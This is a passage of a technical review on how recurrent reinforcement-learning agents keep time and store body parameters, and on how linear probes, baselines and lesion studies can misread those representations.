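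The feedforward agent, which could keep time only with its gaze, followed one fixed path after Ready, left that path at Set, and took a second fixed path to the target. The point where it left the first path depended on the sample interval, so its gaze position preserved the interval for the second half of the trial. Deverett and colleagues call this autostigmergy, the agent's use of its own effects on its surroundings as a memory, and they point to rats that time an interval with a stereotyped series of movements. Compared with the LSTM agent, the feedforward agent learned more slowly, its waits varied more, it tended to wait too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest, and it did worse on new intervals.

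The feedforward agent's hidden units also varied with elapsed time, though less regularly. A probe could decode time from them, but only because the image already shows where the gaze is.

### What random recurrent weights already provide

In one variant, Deverett and colleagues fixed the LSTM's weights at random values and trained only the visual network before it and the layers after it. This agent learned the task as well as the one with a trained LSTM.

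The likely explanation is that even a random recurrent network holds a trace of past events. If that trace differs from moment to moment but repeats across trials, the layers after the LSTM only need to learn which state should trigger an action. The visual network can also learn to send inputs that produce useful patterns in the LSTM.

A probe for time therefore needs the untrained network as a baseline. But even if the probe reads time no better from the trained network than from the untrained one, the policy may still use that time information. The frozen agent, for example, must have relied on a time signal that its recurrent weights were never trained to produce.

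*Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj, 2025) seems to contradict this. Agents with frozen random LSTMs or simple recurrent networks failed to learn a timing task in a three-dimensional maze. But agents with trained versions of these networks also failed, so freezing the weights may not have been the cause.

### A beat every four steps

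In the next experiment the agent had to keep a regular beat. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained an agent to watch a video one frame at a time and mark every fourth frame. At each step it chose either to move on or to mark an interval and move on. A correct mark earned +1, a wrong or missed one −1, and everything else 0. An episode lasted 20 frames, so the highest possible total was 5. The action and value networks were separate, and the researchers analysed only the action network, so whatever they found there was not serving the value estimate. (They leave the value network to future work, noting that Lin, Huang and Richards reported steadily ramping activity in one in 2023.)

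The action network contained an LSTM with 256 units. Most units oscillated at a frequency of 0.25, or one cycle every four steps. The first principal component had the same period and explained 56% of the variance. The second also oscillated and explained 28%. Units with large weights on the marking action oscillated most strongly. Agents trained to mark every second, third or fifth frame gave similar results at the corresponding frequencies.

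The reward would produce much of this in any successful agent. The last layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs h_t, and the agent marks the frame when marking has the higher score. The difference between the scores is

d_t = (w_mark − w_go)·h_t + b.

In an agent that earns full reward, d_t is positive on every fourth step and negative on the other three. A signal with this pattern of signs always has a component at frequency 0.25, so the LSTM's outputs must contain one too, whatever mechanism drives them. The units with large weights on marking contribute most to d_t, so their strong oscillation is unsurprising.

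The frequency does not identify the mechanism either, because any signal that repeats every four steps is the sum of a constant, a wave at frequency 0.25 and a wave at frequency 0.5. A counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and restarts produces such a signal, and so do four units that fire in turn.

The reward alone does not show whether the agent generates the beat itself or picks it up from the video, but tests with altered video do. On a blank video, or one that repeated a single frame, the agent still earned the full 5.00. Every observation was identical, so a policy without memory could not have picked out every fourth frame. The agent must therefore keep time in its recurrent state. The average reward was between 4.59 and 4.99 on seven other videos and 4.35 on a sequence of random frames, so changing images disturb its timing slightly.

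These tests don't show whether the network has a repeating rhythm or has learned a single 20-step pattern that starts at the reset and happens to have five peaks. The second possibility is less likely given the results of a variant in which a red frame appeared at a random point and marks counted only after it. The units oscillated weakly at other frequencies before the red frame and strongly at about 0.25 after it, so the agent timed its beat from the cue. Pednekar and colleagues attribute the change to the reward structure. Reward shaped the response in training, but the network receives only video frames within an episode, so the red frame must be the trigger.

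The same architecture failed to learn the task when the researchers trained it on blank, constant or random video. They conclude that the agent extracts timing from coherent images while learning and later stops depending on them. That may be right, but they gave these agents no more training than the original, which may not have been enough.

### How a linear probe reads a counter, an oscillation and a sequence

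A constructed example shows how the form of the clock affects a probe. A cue comes at step 0, and a linear probe learns to predict the number of steps since the cue, n, from activity at steps 0 to 7. The researcher then applies it to a longer wait that runs to step 15. The clock takes one of three forms:

- a counter, which is one unit with activity n/8;
- an oscillation, which is two units with activities cos(2πn/8) and sin(2πn/8);
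- a sequence, which is 16 units that are each active at one step only, like time cells.

The probe has a very small ridge penalty on its weights and none on its constant.

| Clock | R² at steps 0 to 7 | Reading at step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | 1 | 12 |
| Oscillation | 0.65 | 4.5, as at step 4 |
| Sequence | 1 | 3.5, as at every step after 7 |

The probe scores 1 on both the counter and the sequence, but a longer wait distinguishes them. The counter keeps rising and the probe stays correct. In the sequence, the units for steps 8 to 15 were inactive during training and received no weight, so the probe outputs only its constant, the average of the training labels. A real counter would eventually fail too if it were in the LSTM's hidden state, whose values stay between −1 and 1. Deverett and colleagues found theirs in the cell state, which can hold larger values.

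The oscillation scores 0.65 even though its two units identify each of the first eight steps exactly. The units return to their starting values at the end of the cycle, just when n is highest, and no weighted sum of them can match the high n at the end and the low n at the start. If the oscillation ran twice as fast, the score would drop to 0.19. Probing for the sine and cosine of the phase, as with joint angles, gives an R² of 1. But no probe can distinguish step 12 from step 4, because the activity is the same at both.

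Combining waves with different periods can raise the score. For example, adding a wave of period 4 to the one of period 8 raises it to 0.84. The striatal beat frequency model, a theory of animal timing, likewise combines many oscillating cells, and other cells detect when enough of them peak together. Pednekar and colleagues compare their agent with this model, but acknowledge that the model's oscillating cells keep their own frequencies, while the agent's units changed theirs when the cue came.

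A probe can also fail because the clock changes speed. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, describe three ways one network can time both a 3-second and a 6-second interval. With absolute timing, units are active at the same moments in both intervals, and additional units cover the last three seconds of the longer one. With scaling, the same pattern runs at half speed in the longer interval. With stimulus-specific timing, the two intervals produce unrelated patterns. A probe fitted on 3-second trials and tested on 6-second trials is correct for the first three seconds under absolute timing. Under scaling, it reads 1.5 seconds when three have passed, and under stimulus-specific timing, its output is meaningless.

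Zhou and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 200 units by supervised learning, with a target output that ramped up at the end of the interval. When a continuous input indicated which interval to produce, most units scaled. When two different brief cues indicated it, stimulus-specific units were the most common. The required outputs were identical in both cases, so the way the task presented the interval influenced the code. Although the output was a ramp, relatively few units ramped, and the activity looked more like a sequence. Inferring the form of an agent's clock from its behaviour is therefore risky, and a probe for time should be tested on interval lengths it was not trained on.

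### Time cells supplied by the architecture

The sequences in these networks arose through training. Kabir and colleagues instead built a sequence into the agent's memory, with fixed weights. A first layer contains units that each decay at their own rate s after an input f:

F_s(t) = e^(−s) F_s(t − 1) + f(t).

A second layer takes fixed weighted sums of these decaying units to produce units that peak one after another. The response of a unit with peak time τ to a pulse t steps ago is

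(1/t) · (k^(k+1)/k!) · (t/τ)^(k+1) · e^(−kt/τ),

where k controls how sharp the peak is. This function is largest at t = τ, and its width relative to τ is 1/√(k + 1), the same for all units. Later peaks are therefore wider in proportion. In the maze task the memory had eight peak times, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 steps, so each was about 2.7 times the one before. If all the intervals in a task become 2.7 times as long, the pattern of activity moves along by one unit and keeps its shape.

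The built-in memory made learning much less sensitive to the time scale. In one task, the agent had to classify six durations as short or long. The durations ranged from 30 to 48 steps in the fastest version and from 300 to 480 in the slowest. Agents with the built-in memory learned at similar speeds in every version, while LSTM agents' learning speed depended on the scale.

A probe would find time cells in the built-in memory before any training, so finding them afterwards would not be evidence of what the agent had learned. Time cells also appear in other architectures. Kabir and colleagues examined agents with a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and the built-in memory, and in all three they found units that peaked at particular moments and others that steadily rose or fell. The width of the peaks grew in proportion to their timing only in the built-in memory.

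They also removed the second layer and gave the policy the decaying units directly. These agents learned the maze task less well. Since the second layer only takes weighted sums of the first, any linear probe on the second layer can be rewritten as a linear probe on the first, so elapsed time is just as decodable from the first layer in principle. But the rewritten probe would probably need large weights of opposite sign. A ridge penalty discourages such weights, and a policy may take a long time to learn them. So two representations with the same information can differ a lot in how easily a policy learns to use them.

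### A daily rhythm that continues without daylight

Labash, Stelzer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a world with a regular cycle of day and night, each lasting 20 steps. The agent collects food on a 5 × 5 grid. It receives a reward of +1 for each item and a penalty of 2.5 for every step it spends away from home at night. It observes whether it is day or night, but not how long this will last. Getting home from the food area takes at least four steps, so the agent has to leave before dark to avoid the penalty. It chooses actions using a network with a 128-unit LSTM that estimates the value of each action.

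After four ordinary days, Labash and colleagues held the light constant for four more. The LSTM's activity kept cycling about every 40 steps, and the agent kept leaving the food area at roughly daily intervals. They point out that a counter restarted by each dawn and dusk would have been enough for the training task. Such a counter would have had nothing to restart it under constant light, so the continuing cycle is good evidence of a self-sustaining rhythm.

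They attribute the rhythm entirely to the network. However, the agent still observed its own position, which changed as it moved between the food and home, so its movements may have helped keep the cycle going. Holding its position constant as well as the light would show whether they did.

Training was necessary for this rhythm. Under constant light, the LSTM did not oscillate at the start of training. Oscillations appeared after about 55 episodes, and their amplitude stopped growing after about 100. This is compatible with the success of Deverett and colleagues' frozen LSTM, because a random network whose activity gradually fades can time a single interval after a cue, but keeping a cycle going for days requires different dynamics. Under constant night, the rhythm was less reliable and came and went during training.

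The agent's internal rhythm also adjusts to the light. When the researchers lengthened the second day or night by ten steps, the agent left the food area too early on day 3 but had readjusted by day 6, although training had included no such shifts. This kind of test would help interpret a probe trained on the true time of day. On ordinary days, the internal rhythm matches the true time, so the probe may be reading either. Just after a shift, the two differ by several steps, and the probe's errors would show which one it is reading.

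Two networks trained from different random starts reset their rhythms differently, so networks that behave similarly on ordinary days can have different clocks. In one, an added step of light or darkness shifted the rhythm in both the morning and the evening. In the other, darkness in the morning caused the largest shift.

### Waiting for soup

Timing was most or all of the task in these experiments, but it was one part of a cooking game in *Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Khaluf and colleagues, 2025). The agent puts an onion in an oven, waits 7, 8, 9 or 10 steps for soup, and delivers the soup for a reward of 1. It can observe that the oven is on but not whether the soup is ready. In a dual-task version, the agent also has to judge numbers during the first four steps of cooking, and it receives a reward of 1 for each correct response.

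The researchers recorded when each agent began the unbroken run of attempts at the oven that ended with the soup. The agent with the second task began this run later at all four target durations. The researchers suggest a parallel with people, who also produce longer intervals when another task occupies them.

A simpler explanation is that the dual-task agent may have been slower to try the oven. The measure ignores any earlier attempt that the agent broke off, so it depends on how often the agent tries the oven as well as on any sense of time. An agent without a clock that tried the oven at random on one step in five would record its first check, on average, about four steps after the soup was ready, whatever the target duration. If it tried less often, the delay would be longer. The dual-task agent had a harder task to learn in the same 100,000 training steps, and at the longest duration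 it made only about 53% as many soups. The comparison also rests on one trained agent per task and duration, so the very small p-values describe differences between particular agents.

Pednekar and colleagues found no clear evidence of a timer in the 256-unit LSTM, whose principal components oscillated in complicated ways and reset after each delivery. But they examined only these components and their frequencies, and did not fit a probe for the number of steps since the oven started. The oscillations could still track elapsed time if they take a different value at each step between resets. Because the agent moves around while it waits, such a probe would need a baseline that uses the agent's position.

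An agent without the LSTM also succeeded at the simpler version. It put the onion in and tried the oven at every step until the soup came out. Attempts carried no penalty, so the task did not require tracking elapsed time.

In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) turned the kitchen into a benchmark with several timing tasks. They compared a feedforward network with LSTMs and with continuous-time recurrent networks, which are simpler than LSTMs and modelled more closely on biological neurons. Each recurrent type had versions with 8, 125 and 256 units.

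In the basic task, the feedforward agents again tried the oven almost from the start. The recurrent agents with 125 or 256 units began later, and the delay grew with the target duration. The researchers also tested whether each agent was timing with a fixed routine of movements. They counted the different action sequences it used from different starting positions and took a high count as a sign of internal timing. This is weak evidence because an agent could have a separate fixed routine for each starting position. The randomly acting agent described above would also pass both tests, because it first tries the oven later when the target is longer, and its action sequences vary.

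A second task gives much stronger evidence. The oven runs for either a short or a long interval and then signals that the soup is ready. The agent must deliver the soup to one counter after a short interval and to another after a long one, so random attempts at the oven do not help. The benchmark's timing results include only training runs in which the agent had learned to deliver soup.

| Network | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Of these, runs that told short from long |
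|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 100% | 8.3% |
| Continuous-time, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| Continuous-time, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| Continuous-time, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |

The feedforward agent of Deverett and colleagues could time intervals with its gaze. A cook could in principle do so with its position, but the layout probably prevents this because the cook has to return to the oven to collect the soup, where its position no longer indicates how long it waited. A recurrent state can preserve the duration through the return trip.

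When tested on durations between the two used in training, the larger recurrent agents switched gradually from one counter to the other. They chose the two counters equally often at a duration near the geometric mean of the trained durations, at most about 1.2 times it, whereas for people this point is closer to the arithmetic mean. For trained durations of 2 and 32 steps, the geometric mean is 8 and the arithmetic mean is 17. A network that represented time on a logarithmic scale would be expected to switch near the geometric mean, but the policy could also have happened to place its boundary there, since training rewarded only the two extremes. Probing for both n and log n would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark paper does not analyze the networks' activations.

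The hardest task has several ovens that start at different times. The recurrent agents' performance fell from 79% with two ovens to about 25% with three. The episode clock does not give the time since each oven started, and the time on one oven is a poor predictor of the time on another. A probe that could read both times in the two-oven task would therefore be good evidence that the network keeps two timers at once.

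## When time can be read out but behaviour does not depend on it

A cook that delivers soup to one counter after a short wait and another after a long one must keep some record of the wait. A probe can also find elapsed time in recurrent agents whose task does not require it, and even in untrained networks.

### The same readout on right and wrong trials

In *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*, Huang, Lin and Richards (2022) trained agents to compare two durations. The agent watches one stimulus, waits through a fixed delay, watches a second stimulus, and reports which lasted longer. Each stimulus lasts 10 to 40 seconds, in steps of five, and the two durations always differ. The agent's 512-unit LSTM feeds both the policy and the value estimate. After training, the agents answered almost perfectly.

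The researchers fitted a logistic regression with one class per time step, which predicted the time since the stimulus began with 99.56% accuracy. When they fitted it only to trials the agent answered correctly, it was about as accurate on trials the agent answered incorrectly. It was also perfectly accurate during the delay, when the agent has nothing to time. They conclude that the network's encoding of time is separate from the agent's judgement of duration. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023) reports the same result from comparing correct and incorrect trials with 50 agents and a linear decoder.

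The result from the delay is good evidence that time can be decoded when no answer depends on it, but the comparison of right and wrong trials is weaker evidence. An agent that gets nearly every trial right must remember something that varies with the first duration, because nothing it observes later reveals that duration. The comparison only tests whether wrong answers come from a faulty clock, and an agent can go wrong in other ways. Lin and colleagues' agents sample each action from the policy's probabilities, so the same activity can lead to a right answer on one trial and a wrong one on the next. They also did worst when the two durations were close, where a small error in remembering the first duration would be enough to cause a wrong answer. A better test would probe for the first duration just before the choice and check whether the readout is off for the pairs of durations that the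 agent tends to get wrong.

High decoding accuracy is also easy to reach in this task. Lin and colleagues reset the recurrent state to zero before each trial, and the input during the first stimulus is always the same, so the activity at a given step of that stimulus should be identical on every trial. That leaves at most 40 distinct patterns, few enough for a linear decoder with 128 units to fit almost any labels. The researchers also split the data by single steps, so these test patterns would have exact copies in the training set. An accurate readout then requires only that the network's state differs from one step to the next.

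### What counts as a time cell

Lin and colleagues trained another 50 agents on a memory task that requires no timing. The agent receives one of two stimuli, left or right, waits 40 steps without input, and then must choose the stimulus it did not receive. Agents in both tasks had a 128-unit LSTM. Once the agents were right on more than 90% of trials, the researchers froze the weights, recorded 5,000 episodes and classified every unit using criteria from animal research.

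The criteria use the unit's tuning curve λ(t), which is its average activity at step t across trials. A ramping cell is a unit whose tuning curve has a correlation of at least 0.9 with a straight line. A time cell is a unit with significant temporal information,

I = Σ_t p(t) λ(t) log₂(λ(t)/λ̄),

where p(t) is the probability of being at step t and λ̄ is the unit's mean activity. To count as significant, I must exceed 99% of the values from shuffled data, in which the researchers shift each trial's activity by a random number of steps before averaging. A unit must also behave similarly on odd and even trials, and it can qualify as both a time cell and a ramping cell.

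Trained agents had time cells and ramping cells in both tasks. In untrained networks, almost every unit qualified as a time cell and none as a ramping cell. Time cells were so common there because the random shifts used in the shuffling flatten the average curve. A unit will therefore usually exceed the shuffled values if its activity changes in the same way on every trial, even if it only fades from the start and never peaks in the middle. Lin and colleagues add that sorting a recurrent network's units by peak time is bound to produce something that looks like a sequence.

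Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, seem to disagree, because they conclude that an LSTM has to learn its sequence of time cells. But they use a stricter standard, which requires the peaks of different units to be spread over the whole delay. A network of fading units fails it because all its units peak at the start.

An agent can compare durations without a sequence of time cells. In one study, agents had to pick the longest of three stimuli, and each recurrent unit rotated or decayed at its own rate. With one structured set of starting values, the units formed a sequence before any training, and the agents chose correctly on about 88% of trials. When all units decayed without rotating, their activity peaked in only two or three of the delay's 30 steps, but the agents chose correctly on about 87% of trials.

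### Why a fading memory contains the time

Suppose a cue sets a unit's activity to h₀, and the activity then decays with time constant τ:

h(t) = h₀ exp(−t/τ).

Taking logarithms gives ln h(t) = ln h₀ − t/τ, which is linear in t. Solving for t gives

t = τ (ln h₀ − ln h(t)).

A single unit's activity therefore determines the elapsed time exactly, as long as h₀ is the same on every trial. If h₀ varies, for instance with the brightness of the cue, two units with different time constants and the same h₀ are enough, because h₀ cancels in the ratio of their activities. This only requires a gradually fading trace of the cue, not a mechanism for timing.

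A linear probe can approximate elapsed time by combining units with different time constants, even though it cannot take a logarithm. In a constructed example, three units start at 1 and decay with time constants of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The probe has to predict times spread evenly over a 40-step delay.

| Time constants of the units the probe reads | R² | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.56 | 7.6 steps |
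| 10 steps | 0.81 | 5.1 steps |
| 20 steps | 0.94 | 2.8 steps |
| 5 and 10 steps | 0.94 | 2.8 steps |
| 5, 10 and 20 steps | 0.999 | 0.4 steps |

With all three units, the best linear readout is

t̂ = 55.0 − 31.7 h₅ + 109.6 h₁₀ − 134.0 h₂₀,

where the subscripts are the time constants. It gives −1.1 at step 0, 20.0 at step 20, 30.5 at step 30 and 38.9 at step 40. It fails on longer delays. At step 60 it gives 48.6, and it never exceeds 55, because all three units fade to zero. It also needs very clean activity. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each unit would add an error of about 1.8 steps.

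LSTM units can decay in just this way. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) shows that without input, a unit's cell state decays with time constant

T = 1 / ln(1 + exp(−b)),

where b is the bias of the forget gate, which controls how much the unit keeps from one step to the next. Biases of about 1.5, 2.3 and 3.0 give the three time constants in the example. A bias of 0, which is close to a common starting value, gives only 1.4 steps.

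Short time constants may explain why Lin and colleagues found no ramping cells before training. Over a 40-step delay, a decaying unit with a time constant of 1.4 steps has an absolute correlation with time of less than 0.5, and it would need a time constant of more than about 10 steps to reach 0.9.

The formula omits the signals between units, and *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (2021) reports a case where the exponential decay disappeared after training. Elapsed time can still be decoded without exact exponentials if activity keeps changing in the same way after each cue, as it probably did in the frozen random LSTM of Deverett and colleagues.

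Time information that a network has before training is not always enough for good behaviour. Lu and colleagues froze the recurrent and input weights of their structured network at their starting values and trained only the layers that read from it. Accuracy reached about 50%, compared with 88% after full training. When the frozen weights were random instead, accuracy was about 34%, close to chance for three stimuli.

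### Ramps and the value estimate

Ramping cells are better evidence of learning than time cells because they appeared only after training. They were also more common in the timing task than in the memory task. Agents that had learned the timing task then learned the memory task easily, but success in the opposite order depended heavily on the random seed. Training on the timing task evidently teaches agents something that training on the memory task often does not.

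Still, a ramping cell may not be a clock that the policy uses. Under Lin and colleagues' criterion, a unit that merely decays slowly can count as a ramping cell, and remembering a stimulus for 40 steps favours slow decay. The numbers of ramping cells in the two tasks are also hard to compare, because the researchers analysed activity during both the stimuli and the delay in the timing task, but only during the delay in the memory task, when the network receives no input.

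The value estimate is another possible source of ramps. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Lin and colleagues used, a guaranteed reward of 1 at the end of a 40-step delay is worth 0.67 at the start. An accurate value estimate therefore rises almost linearly from 0.67 to 1 over the delay. A linear probe given only this estimate would predict elapsed time with an R² of 0.997.

To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues gave the policy and the value estimate separate LSTMs and trained them on the memory task. Many of these agents failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value network contained many time cells and ramping cells, and its activity was almost the same after left and right stimuli. The policy network had almost no ramping cells. Its units oscillated during the delay, and most responded in opposite ways to the two stimuli, which the policy needs to tell apart.

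This is the study's strongest evidence that a readout of time can come from something other than choosing actions. However, the experiment covers only the memory task, so it does not show what a separate policy network would contain if the agent had to compare durations. The researchers also do not report how well a probe could decode time from the policy network, whose oscillations may well contain that information.

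In a simpler version of the memory task, the agent should always choose left, so it can forget the stimulus. The stimulus was decodable at the start of the delay, but decoding accuracy fell to chance by the end. In the normal task, the stimulus remained decodable throughout. Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both versions, so the encoding of time, unlike that of the stimulus, did not depend on whether the agent needed to remember the stimulus.

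*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* compares the activity of recurrent networks with beliefs, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the environment's hidden states. Some untrained networks allowed accurate value estimates and partly resembled beliefs, but only trained networks had activity that also changed over time as beliefs would. A probe's scores at single time steps may therefore look similar before and after training, even when the network's dynamics have changed a great deal.

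### Removing time cells, ramping cells and random units

Lin and colleagues also removed units from trained agents in two ways. To lesion a unit, they held its hidden state and cell state at zero throughout the trial, which also disturbs the other recurrent units. To silence a unit, they set it to zero only in the copy of its activity sent to the later layers, which leaves the LSTM's recurrent activity intact. They removed 5 to 125 units, in steps of 5, and repeated this with 50 random selections per agent for each type of unit.

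Removing time cells or ramping cells reduced performance by about as much as removing random units, in both tasks and whether the units were lesioned or silenced. Many more units had to be silenced than lesioned before performance dropped. Lin and colleagues infer that time cells and ramping cells matter largely because they help to sustain the recurrent activity from which the policy computes its actions, and less because any particular unit is tuned to time.

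If removing each type of unit does equal damage, the policy may not use time, or its time code may be spread over the whole population. In the example with three decaying units, the clock is a weighted sum of the units rather than any single one. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* reports a population-wide time code, with no separate group of units for time, in recurrent networks trained to respond after learned delays. Removing one type of unit at a time could never isolate the clock in such a network.

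The groups that Lin and colleagues compared also overlap. If 110 of the 128 units were time cells, for instance, a random selection of 20 units would contain about 17 of them, so removing random units would be nearly the same experiment as removing time cells.

Lesions can have unequal effects when the groups of units differ more. In the 50-unit network of Lu and colleagues, accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed about 20 of the fastest-oscillating units, but dropped immediately when they started with the slowest. The agent therefore depends on its slow units. But slow units are also well suited to storing an earlier duration, so this lesion doesn't show whether the agent needs them to track the current time or to remember a past interval.

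### An agent that moves while it waits

During the delay in these tasks, only the network's own activity changes. Lin and colleagues built another version of the memory task in which the agent moves around a triangular arena while it waits. The agent sees the arena from above and has to go to the correct corner after the delay. Some of its 256 recurrent units again looked like time cells and ramping cells.

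The researchers measured how much information each unit carried about the stimulus, the time and the agent's location together. They then randomised each variable in turn to see how much information this removed. Randomising location caused a significant loss (p = 0.00001), but randomising time (p = 0.117) or the stimulus (p = 0.144) did not. A unit that seems to respond to the tenth step of the delay may therefore be responding to the place where the agent usually is at that step.

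The network may still have had information about time despite this result. The agent had to remember the stimulus to choose correctly, yet the loss for the stimulus was not significant either. The agent may have waited nearer to the correct corner, so that its location preserved the answer. Alternatively, the test may have missed information spread across many units because it measured each unit separately. Comparing a probe on the whole population with a baseline that uses only location would help to decide between these explanations.

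### Loops that follow the behaviour

A time probe may also pick up the phase of a repeated behaviour. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three types of recurrent network on mazes and arcade-style games. The agent plays the same maze or level several times in a row, and its recurrent state carries over from one episode to the next. Once the agent settles into a routine, the recurrent state traces a closed loop whose period matches the length of the episode. The state ends each loop within about 0.00001 of where it started.

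When the researchers disturbed the recurrent state, it usually returned to the loop, though this took much longer in two games where moving enemies or prey make the observations less regular. In random networks, small disturbances grew.

Li and colleagues explain the loops by showing that trained networks shrink the differences between nearby states. If u is the input and f is the function that updates the recurrent state h, then in the region around the loop

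‖f(u, h) − f(u, h′)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖, with λ < 1.

If two states receive the same inputs for T steps, the distance between them shrinks to at most λ^T times its original value. With λ = 0.9 and a 50-step episode, at most about 0.5% of the original distance remains. Within this region, recent observations therefore largely determine the state's position on the loop.

A probe for the number of steps since the reset could score very well on such an agent by decoding the agent's progress through its routine, because each point on the loop corresponds to one step. Repeated observations drive these loops, whereas the daily rhythm that Labash and colleagues found continued under constant light. To tell progress from elapsed time, a researcher could hold the agent in place for ten steps halfway along its route. If the readout tracks progress, it should be about ten steps behind the true time once the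 agent moves on.

A policy can act incorrectly even when its phase can be read out. Li and colleagues started a trained network from 100,000 random recurrent states and repeatedly replayed one recorded sequence of observations. Most of the resulting loops kept pace with the observations but produced the wrong actions. A probe could decode the phase from such a loop, but an agent in that state would not follow the route.

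They also tested whether agents use the part of the recurrent state that correlates with the route's shape. When they supplied this part from a successful loop and randomised the rest, agents typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. When they randomised only this part, the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that the policy uses information about its route, but the researchers did not run the same test for phase or elapsed time.

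## Reading the body from a policy

A probe can decode elapsed time from any network whose activity drifts, but a body parameter that no sensor measures affects the policy's inputs only through the results of the agent's actions. The agent has no such results at the first step, so a probe for the parameter should start at chance and improve as the agent moves.

### What a robot hand stored about its cube

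*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) followed a probe through the episode in this way. OpenAI trained LSTM policies in simulation to handle a cube with a five-fingered robot hand. One policy turned a plain block to a target orientation, and another flipped a Rubik's cube and rotated its faces. The simulated physics varied between episodes, and the range of variation widened during training. OpenAI calls this method automatic domain randomization.

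The probe's input was the sum of the LSTM's hidden state and cell state, z = h + c. Because h = o ⊙ tanh(c), each entry of h has the same sign as the matching entry of c and is no larger in magnitude, so the sum lies between c and 2c and mostly reflects the cell state. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average. The researchers recorded states at steps 1, 30, 60 and 120, where each step lasted 0.08 seconds. They tested the probe in new environments with newly drawn parameter values.

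None of the four probed parameters is a property of the hand. The last column of the table gives the score of a probe that always answers "above average", assuming the values are spread evenly over the range.

| Parameter | What it describes | Range for the Rubik's cube | Always "above average" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube size | The object | 49 to 66 mm | 53% |
| Cube mass | The object | 36 to 158 g | 56% |
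| Gravity | The surroundings | 6 to 14 m/s² | 53% |
| Time step | The timing of the simulation | 0.05 to 0.13 s | 50% |

Probe accuracy was close to chance at the first step. It then rose to over 80% for cube size but was only 50 to 60% for cube mass. OpenAI suggests that the policy stores what matters to the task, since making the cube larger hinders turning a face more than making it heavier does. The block policy carried more information about mass than the Rubik's cube policy, which OpenAI links to the block policy's frequent tossing of the block.

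The 50 to 60% accuracy for mass is hardly evidence that the network stored anything about it. Always answering "above average" would be right 56% of the time for the Rubik's cube and 65% for the block, because the average mass lies below the middle of each range.

The size result is solid as a readout, but it needs one more baseline. The policy receives the fingertip positions and the cube's pose. A fingertip pressing on a face is about half a cube's width from the cube's centre, so a single observation may be enough to determine the size once the fingers have closed. Chance accuracy at the first step doesn't rule this out, because the hand may not have gripped the cube yet. Probing the current observation alone at steps 30, 60 and 120 would show how much of the 80% accuracy depends on memory.

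OpenAI also trained a probe to choose among eight equal bins of cube size, each about 2 mm wide. The entropy of the probe's output, a measure of its uncertainty, is 3 bits when all eight bins are equally likely. It fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to a guess among four equally likely bins. OpenAI's conclusion that the policy stores only as much as it needs to act optimally is too strong, because a better probe might have extracted more, and the fingers may have been unable to measure the cube more finely.

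Across four block policies trained on increasingly varied physics, probe accuracy for cube size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68% to 83%. This trend makes sense because identifying the cube is more useful when the physics varies more. But the first three policies also trained for progressively longer (0.64, 4.37 and 13.76 days), so longer training may account for part of the rise.

### A broken joint

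In a separate experiment, OpenAI changed the hand itself but measured only behaviour. It ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy had to flip the cube 50 times. Without disturbance, the time per flip settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. In other trials, after the 10th and 30th flips, the researchers erased the policy's recurrent state, resampled the physics parameters, or disabled a random joint.

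Erasing the recurrent state sharply slowed the next flip, although the hand, the cube and the physics stayed the same, so the policy had been relying on information in its memory. That information may have been about the physics, but the reset also erased short-lived information, such as how the cube was moving, which the policy could recover within a few steps.

Disabling a joint partway through a trial caused a jump in failures, which then gradually declined. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where a joint was broken from the start, and in those trials it never did as well as with an intact hand. OpenAI suggests that the recurrent state may have settled into representing an intact hand and become hard to change, or that the policy may have done better when the joint was broken from the start because it had at least ten more flips to learn about the fault.

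A probe trained to identify the disabled joint could help distinguish between these explanations. If its readout kept indicating an intact hand for many flips after the break, that would support the first explanation. If it identified the right joint almost at once while failures stayed high, the policy's difficulty would be in acting on the fault rather than detecting it.

The hand might also improve without storing anything about the joint, by drifting into a grip that doesn't need the broken finger. The grip would then persist because the fingers are already in place. Erasing the recurrent state after the policy has adapted would test this. If performance survives, the hand's posture is maintaining the adaptation.

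### Adapting to an unfamiliar body

Policies for walking robots adapt in much the same way. Each training episode uses a new body, perhaps with heavier legs or a weaker motor, and the best action for one body is often poor for another. A policy with memory therefore earns more reward if its actions depend on how the body has responded so far. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts through its recurrent state. When a joint moves less than it should after a command, the shortfall changes that state, and the next command is larger.

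A policy can adapt to its body without estimating the body's properties. For example, a simple controller might keep adding to its command for as long as a joint sags below its target. To hold a given load, a motor with half the strength needs twice the command, so the controller's accumulated correction ends up twice as large. A probe could read the motor's strength from that correction, even though the controller only computed a running sum of errors. Whether to call the sum a representation of the motor is partly a matter of taste, but the strength read from it would be wrong as soon as the load changed.

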